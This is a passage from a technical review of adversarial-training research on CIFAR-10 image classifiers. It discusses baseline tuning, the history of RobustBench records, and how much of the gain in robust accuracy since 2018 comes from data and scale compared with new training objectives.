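Researchers in other areas of machine learning have found similar gaps after re-tuning. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared seven variants of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, and searched 100 random configurations for each. With enough search and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original 2014 version.

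Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers in that field had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, gave each loss function 50 rounds of automated tuning with the same network and data. The old losses performed about as well as the new ones.

In the third case, a clearer improvement remained after the baseline was tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers for training language models. Earlier papers had claimed that alternatives to AdamW, the standard choice, were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double a small model's training speed. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives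 were 1.4 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

These parallels make it less likely that adversarial training researchers are unusually careless. They don't show how large the tuning gaps in adversarial training are, because the methods and measures are quite different.

### Undertuned new methods and the cost of searching

New methods can be undertuned too. Adding RPAT to TRADES, for example, lowered AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.62% to 47.47%. TRADES already penalises changes in the predictions, so the combination may need a smaller β than TRADES alone, but Wang and Liu kept β at 6 and gave the RPAT penalty its usual weight of 1. The small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether the two ideas are compatible.

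SORA may also have room to improve. On CIFAR-10, raising its largest step from 2 to 2.5 times the perturbation budget increased PGD-10 accuracy by about 1 point and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. A similar change might close its robustness gap to N-FGSM on TissueMNIST but eliminate its lead in clean accuracy.

Researchers often lack the compute to run a full search for every method. At the speed measured in Pan and Yao's benchmark, 50 runs of PGD-AT with a ResNet-18 on one small dataset would take about four days. Tuning twenty methods this way on three datasets would take many times longer, and Wide ResNets are slower still. Screening configurations with a shorter attack, as Mendes and colleagues did, reduces this time but does not eliminate it. Requiring 50 trials per method would therefore limit such comparisons to well-funded laboratories.

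Equal tuning budgets can also favour the baseline. Research groups have been publishing good settings for PGD-AT since 2018, so ten new trials can start close to the best known configuration. Ten trials of a months-old method may not find the right range for its main setting.

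## What has raised robust accuracy since 2018

Because papers often compare new methods with weak baselines, adding up their reported gains would exaggerate progress. RobustBench gives a better measure, since its scores do not depend on the baselines in the original papers. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the leading networks' accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44% in 2018 to 75% in 2024.

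Most of that rise came from more training images, larger networks and longer training. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 web images to CIFAR-10 in 2019. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combined stronger augmentation with weight averaging and used no extra images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained on millions of images from a generative model, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used hundreds of millions.

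The table also includes hypersphere embedding, an earlier method by Pang and colleagues that normalises the features and weights in the network's last layer, and MeanSparse (Amini and colleagues, 2024), which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values. *VanillaBench* lists MeanSparse as the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024.

| Year | Source | Network | Extra images | Objective | AutoAttack (%) |
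|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | Wide ResNet | None | PGD-AT | 44.04 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | None | TRADES | 53.08 |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Web | TRADES | 59.53 |
| 2020 | Rice and colleagues | WRN-34-20 | None | PGD-AT | 53.42 |
| 2020 | Hypersphere embedding | WRN-34-20 | None | Modified adversarial training | 53.74 |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | None | TRADES | 57.20 |
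| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | Web | TRADES | 65.88 |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | None | TRADES | 60.07 |
| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | Generated | TRADES | 70.69 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | Generated | TRADES | 73.71 |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | WRN-94-16 | Generated | TRADES, then a change after training | 75.28 |

### The record in October 2020

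In October 2020, the best published robust accuracy without extra data was 53.74%, from hypersphere embedding. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD-AT reached 53.42% on the same architecture, WRN-34-20. The 0.32-point gap is about what chance would produce between two runs of the same recipe. TRADES had reached 53.08% in early 2019 with a network half as wide, so the record without extra data had risen by only 0.66 points in almost two years.

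The robust accuracy of PGD-AT has risen 9.4 points since 2018 with the same training objective. Early stopping, higher weight decay and a wider network probably explain most of this gain, but the two published scores do not show how much each contributed.

Gowal and colleagues confirmed that the 2020 PGD-AT score was roughly right. They retrained a WRN-34-20 with PGD-AT and obtained 52.91% under their own set of attacks, compared with 53.38% for Rice and colleagues' network. The small gap is consistent with how each group chose checkpoints, since Rice and colleagues used the test images and Gowal and colleagues used separate ones.

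That PGD-AT network would still be average on the leaderboard. The 98 models in *VanillaBench* have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%, almost exactly the network's score. Many of these models use smaller networks or aim for faster training, so their ideas may still have worked, but the average shows how few papers have beaten a well-tuned baseline on a large network.

### Averaging, activation and network size

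Gowal and colleagues raised the record by combining TRADES, weight averaging, the SiLU activation function and a larger network. They also measured each change separately, and the next table gives the gains in percentage points under their full set of attacks. The first three rows are for WRN-28-10.

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With extra web images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of PGD-AT | +1.11 | +1.04 |
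| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| WRN-46-15 instead of WRN-28-20 | +0.96 | +0.66 |

Averaging helped about as much as replacing PGD-AT with TRADES, and it adds very little compute. It also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping time mattered less. SiLU was the best activation function with and without extra images, while the ranking of the others changed. The two networks in the last row each take about five hours to train, and the deeper, narrower one is more robust.

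Without extra images, the gains from TRADES, averaging and SiLU sum to 3.3 points. Rebuffi and colleagues later trained a WRN-28-10 with all three and obtained 54.44% robust accuracy, 3.6 points above the PGD-AT baseline. The gains therefore roughly added up, unlike those from label smoothing and Softplus in Pang and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is only approximate, because the later runs also used larger batches and more epochs.

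The larger network contributed less to the 2020 record than its size suggests. The combined recipe reached 56.86% on WRN-34-20, and moving to WRN-70-16 added only 0.34 points. Rebuffi and colleagues gained 1.5 points from the same change. Without extra images, they gained 2.7 points by moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters. Gowal and colleagues gained 3.1 points from that same increase with extra images.

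### Extra photographs

Extra images had a much larger effect. Adding 500,000 web images raised the robust accuracy of PGD-AT on WRN-28-10 from 50.80% to 58.41%. That run also trained for 400 epochs instead of 200, counting 50,000 images as one epoch. With the extra images and only 200 epochs, the network scored 57.37%, so about 6.6 of the 7.6 points remain at equal training length. Longer training helped only with the extra images. Without them, 400 epochs gave 50.16%, slightly less than 200 epochs did.

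The choice of images also affected robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues selected new sets from the same web collection, taking the images that an ordinary classifier scored highest for each class. Training on 200,000 of these images gave 57.29% robust accuracy, 500,000 gave 59.12%, and a million gave 58.89%. The difference between the last two is within the noise, so doubling the set brought no measurable gain. A larger selection has to include images that fit the ten classes less well. Raising the share of web images in each batch from 50% to 70% added almost another percentage point.

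The best learning-rate schedule depended on the rest of the training setup. A smooth cosine schedule scored 3.3 points below the usual schedule of sharp drops for the PGD-AT baseline, but 0.24 points above it on WRN-70-16 with averaging and extra images.

### Augmentation that needs averaging

Rice and colleagues had found that cutout and mixup did not improve the best checkpoint. Rebuffi and colleagues showed that such augmentation can help if training also averages the weights. Their best technique was CutMix, the cut-and-paste augmentation from the usual transformer recipe. The ordinary alternative adds a border to the image and then crops it at random. On WRN-28-10, the two techniques gave these robust accuracies:

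| Augmentation | Without averaging (%) | With averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Padding and cropping | 53.66 | 54.44 |
| CutMix | 52.5 | 57.50 |

The 52.5% comes from comparing a single CutMix network with an ensemble of two. Averaging the two networks' predictions gave 56.35%, 3.82 points higher than one of them alone.

CutMix lowers robust accuracy by about 1.1 points on its own, and averaging raises it by 0.8, but together they raise it by 3.8. Researchers who changed one setting at a time from a baseline without averaging would have rejected CutMix, even though it improves a baseline with averaging.

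Rebuffi and colleagues explain the result by comparing snapshots of the weights from a single CutMix run. Three late snapshots had nearly the same robust accuracy, between 52.9% and 53.2%, but on the 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Averaging the weights works somewhat like averaging the predictions of several networks, so errors that only one snapshot makes tend to disappear. With padding and cropping, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, so including them harms the average.

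They infer from this that averaging helps more when there is less overfitting. But one of their results conflicts with this, because averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74% with no augmentation, where overfitting should be worst. That gain is even larger than the one with CutMix. Averaging may help in more than one way, for instance by smoothing out a badly timed checkpoint.

CutMix raised robust accuracy by 2.9 to 3.6 points on all four Wide ResNets, and the combination reached 60.07% on WRN-70-16. On ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, CutMix raised robust accuracy by only 1.8 and 2.3 points and lowered clean accuracy. Smaller networks may lack the capacity to fit the altered images.

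The padding-and-cropping baseline in this comparison may have been slightly undertuned. It did best with a decay rate of 0.9925 for the average, which covers about 130 training steps, while CutMix did best at 0.999, or about 1,000 steps. The paper gives 0.999 as its general setting, so the baseline may have used that value too. The effect on WRN-70-16 is probably small, because the baseline's 57.17% there agrees with the score Gowal and colleagues had published.

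### Generated images and compute

A diffusion model creates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Once trained on CIFAR-10, it can generate as many new images as the available compute allows. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) studied how robustness transfers from generated images to real ones, and how to select generators and individual images.

Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% with generated images, 10.6 points above the 2021 result, using the same WRN-70-16 architecture and the TRADES objective. They also trained for longer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the images. Longer training on the original 50,000 images alone would probably not have produced it, since doubling the number of epochs did not help Gowal and colleagues' baseline. Peng and colleagues then modified the architecture and reached 71.07%, a further 0.4 points.

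Bartoldson and colleagues investigated how to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and training images. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators of different quality, measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. One of the formulas they fitted to the test loss is

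$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become, and $B$ and $E$ depend on the FID. Training takes about $C=7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations. Substituting $D=C/(7822N)$ and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}},\qquad N^*\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D^*\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

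The fitted exponents are 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for the number of images, so both should grow at nearly the same rate.

By this rule, the WRN-70-16 from 2023 was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a WRN-82-8 on more images. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, a gain of 0.9 points, with less than a third as many parameters. Higher-quality generated images may also have contributed to the gain.

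Their best network, a WRN-94-16, gained another 2.1 points from more compute. It trained on 500 million samples, as many as in 10,000 epochs of CIFAR-10, with seven generated images for every CIFAR-10 image. By their formula, the run took roughly 100 times as much compute as 200 epochs of adversarial training on a WRN-34-20, the architecture of the 2020 PGD-AT network.

### The predicted ceiling

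Scaling may not keep raising robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that it will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, compared with about $10^{21}$ for their best network. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain. Even at $10^{25}$ operations, their three fits give losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 for one of the generators. The fits are also based on Wide ResNets and the TRADES loss, so a better architecture or objective could change the curve.

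A small human study gave some support for the ceiling. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled the best network. If people labeled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the attack hid the original object or made the image resemble another class. Removing these images would raise the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

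The two estimates of 90% could agree by coincidence, because the study had only three participants and the altered images came from an attack on one network. Still, some of the remaining errors are clearly due to the test rather than the training method, because a perturbation of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what a person sees.

### Attributing the gains

The steps from the 2020 PGD-AT score to the 2024 result add up to 20.3 points.

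| Change | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, averaging, SiLU and other settings on WRN-34-20 | 53.42 | 56.86 | 3.44 |
| Larger network | 56.86 | 57.20 | 0.34 |
| CutMix and adjusted averaging | 57.20 | 60.07 | 2.87 |
| Generated images and other training changes | 60.07 | 70.69 | 10.62 |
| Smaller network and more images at equal compute | 70.69 | 71.59 | 0.90 |
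| More compute, for a larger network and more images | 71.59 | 73.71 | 2.12 |

These are the gains as they happened, and their sizes could differ if the changes had come in another order. The largest gain is the hardest to attribute because it combines generated images with other changes in training. But only the first row includes a new objective, TRADES, which added about 1 point in matched runs. Even if its effect were twice as large here, it would explain only a tenth of the total gain.

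Even so, every record in the history table from Gowal and colleagues onwards uses TRADES, a loss from early 2019. Its 1-point advantage is useful to anyone competing for the top score, and it remained when training used 500,000 extra images. Bartoldson and colleagues adopted TRADES along with the rest of the 2023 recipe, so their results do not show how much it contributes with hundreds of millions of images.

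MeanSparse raised the score of the 2024 network by 1.6 points without further training, an exception to the pattern of gains from scale. It suppresses small internal variations, which could also make gradients less useful to an attacker, so the gain should be tested with attacks designed for MeanSparse. Croce and colleagues invite such tests to keep defences from being tailored to AutoAttack.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

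Among new training ideas, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a good candidate for a real improvement. Wu, Xia and Wang proposed it in 2020. Its objective adds a second maximisation, over changes $v$ to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v\in V}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The set $V$ allows only weight changes $v$ that are small compared with the weights. To keep the loss low, training has to find weights around which the loss changes slowly. This is meant to reduce the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images.

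*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists AWP among the leading RobustBench entries, with 56.17% robust accuracy on WRN-34-10 without extra data. The next table compares this with other results for the same architecture and data.

| Year | Training on WRN-34-10 | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | TRADES, released network | 53.08 |
| 2020 | TRADES with weight decay 5e-4, mean of five runs | 53.94 |
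| 2020 | AWP | 56.17 |
| 2021 | TRADES with SiLU and averaging | 55.13 |
| 2021 | TRADES with SiLU, averaging and CutMix | 58.09 |
| 2025 | RPAT++ | 54.97 |

AWP scores 2.2 points higher than the retuned TRADES and 1.0 point higher than TRADES with SiLU and averaging, so its gain over TRADES is unlikely to come from weight decay alone. But the comparisons are not matched. The two 2021 scores also come from Gowal and colleagues' set of attacks instead of AutoAttack, although the two usually agree closely.

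The evidence for AWP is weaker when training uses extra web images. AWP scored 60.04% on WRN-28-10, only 0.5 points above Carmon and colleagues' 2019 result. Gowal and colleagues reached 62.80% on that architecture without AWP. This may be because AWP and extra images both reduce overfitting, so their benefits overlap.

AWP may overlap with weight averaging too. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, other researchers have argued that averaging also leads to weights around which the loss changes slowly. Training TRADES with and without each method would show how much AWP still adds to a baseline that has both good weight decay and averaging.

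The table shows that robust accuracy on WRN-34-10, with the training data also held fixed, rose by 5.0 points between 2019 and 2021, or about 2.5 points a year, mostly through averaging, activation and augmentation. RPAT++, an extended method that Wang and Liu published in 2025, scored 3.1 points below the best 2021 recipe. The two recipes differ in more than their central idea, so adding RPAT++ to the 2021 recipe might still improve results. But the gap suggests that good training settings spread slowly between research groups.

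### Generated images that resemble the test set

Training on generated images may make networks look more robust than they are. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues suggest that scores may be inflated because the features of generated training images are very similar to those of the benchmark's test images. Pan and Yao cite that work as showing that huge generated datasets can bias robustness estimates upwards, and ban extra and generated images from their own benchmark. Both co-wrote the earlier paper, so their citation is not independent confirmation.

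Good generated images should resemble the test images, because both are meant to come from the same distribution as the training set. Similarity alone therefore does not prove that a score is inflated. The 10.6-point gain that came with generated images, the largest in the record, would be misleading if it depended on closeness to these 10,000 test images and shrank on new photographs of the same kind. Testing the leading networks on a newly collected set, with the same attack, would help to check this.

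The ban makes sense for comparing training methods, even if generated images do improve robust accuracy. A method trained with 50 million generated images has an advantage over one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, regardless of the loss function each uses.

### The remaining loss of clean accuracy

Clean accuracy has risen along with robust accuracy. The best networks without extra data had 85.3% clean accuracy in 2020 and 87.3% in 2021. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.7% with generated images. More and better training images have raised both accuracies, whereas changing β in TRADES raises one and lowers the other.

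Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, and *VanillaBench* measures the gap. Its 98 robust CIFAR-10 models have a mean clean accuracy of 87.5%, 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier. The mean gap is 7.6 points when the models are compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and 7.9 points for the fewer than half that have an exact match.

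The most robust networks lose less clean accuracy. MeanSparse has 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier but only about 2 points below ordinary Wide ResNets, which score between 95.3% and 96.0%. Those Wide ResNets were trained without generated images, which might have improved their clean accuracy too, so the clean accuracy lost to robustness under equal conditions could be more than 2 points.
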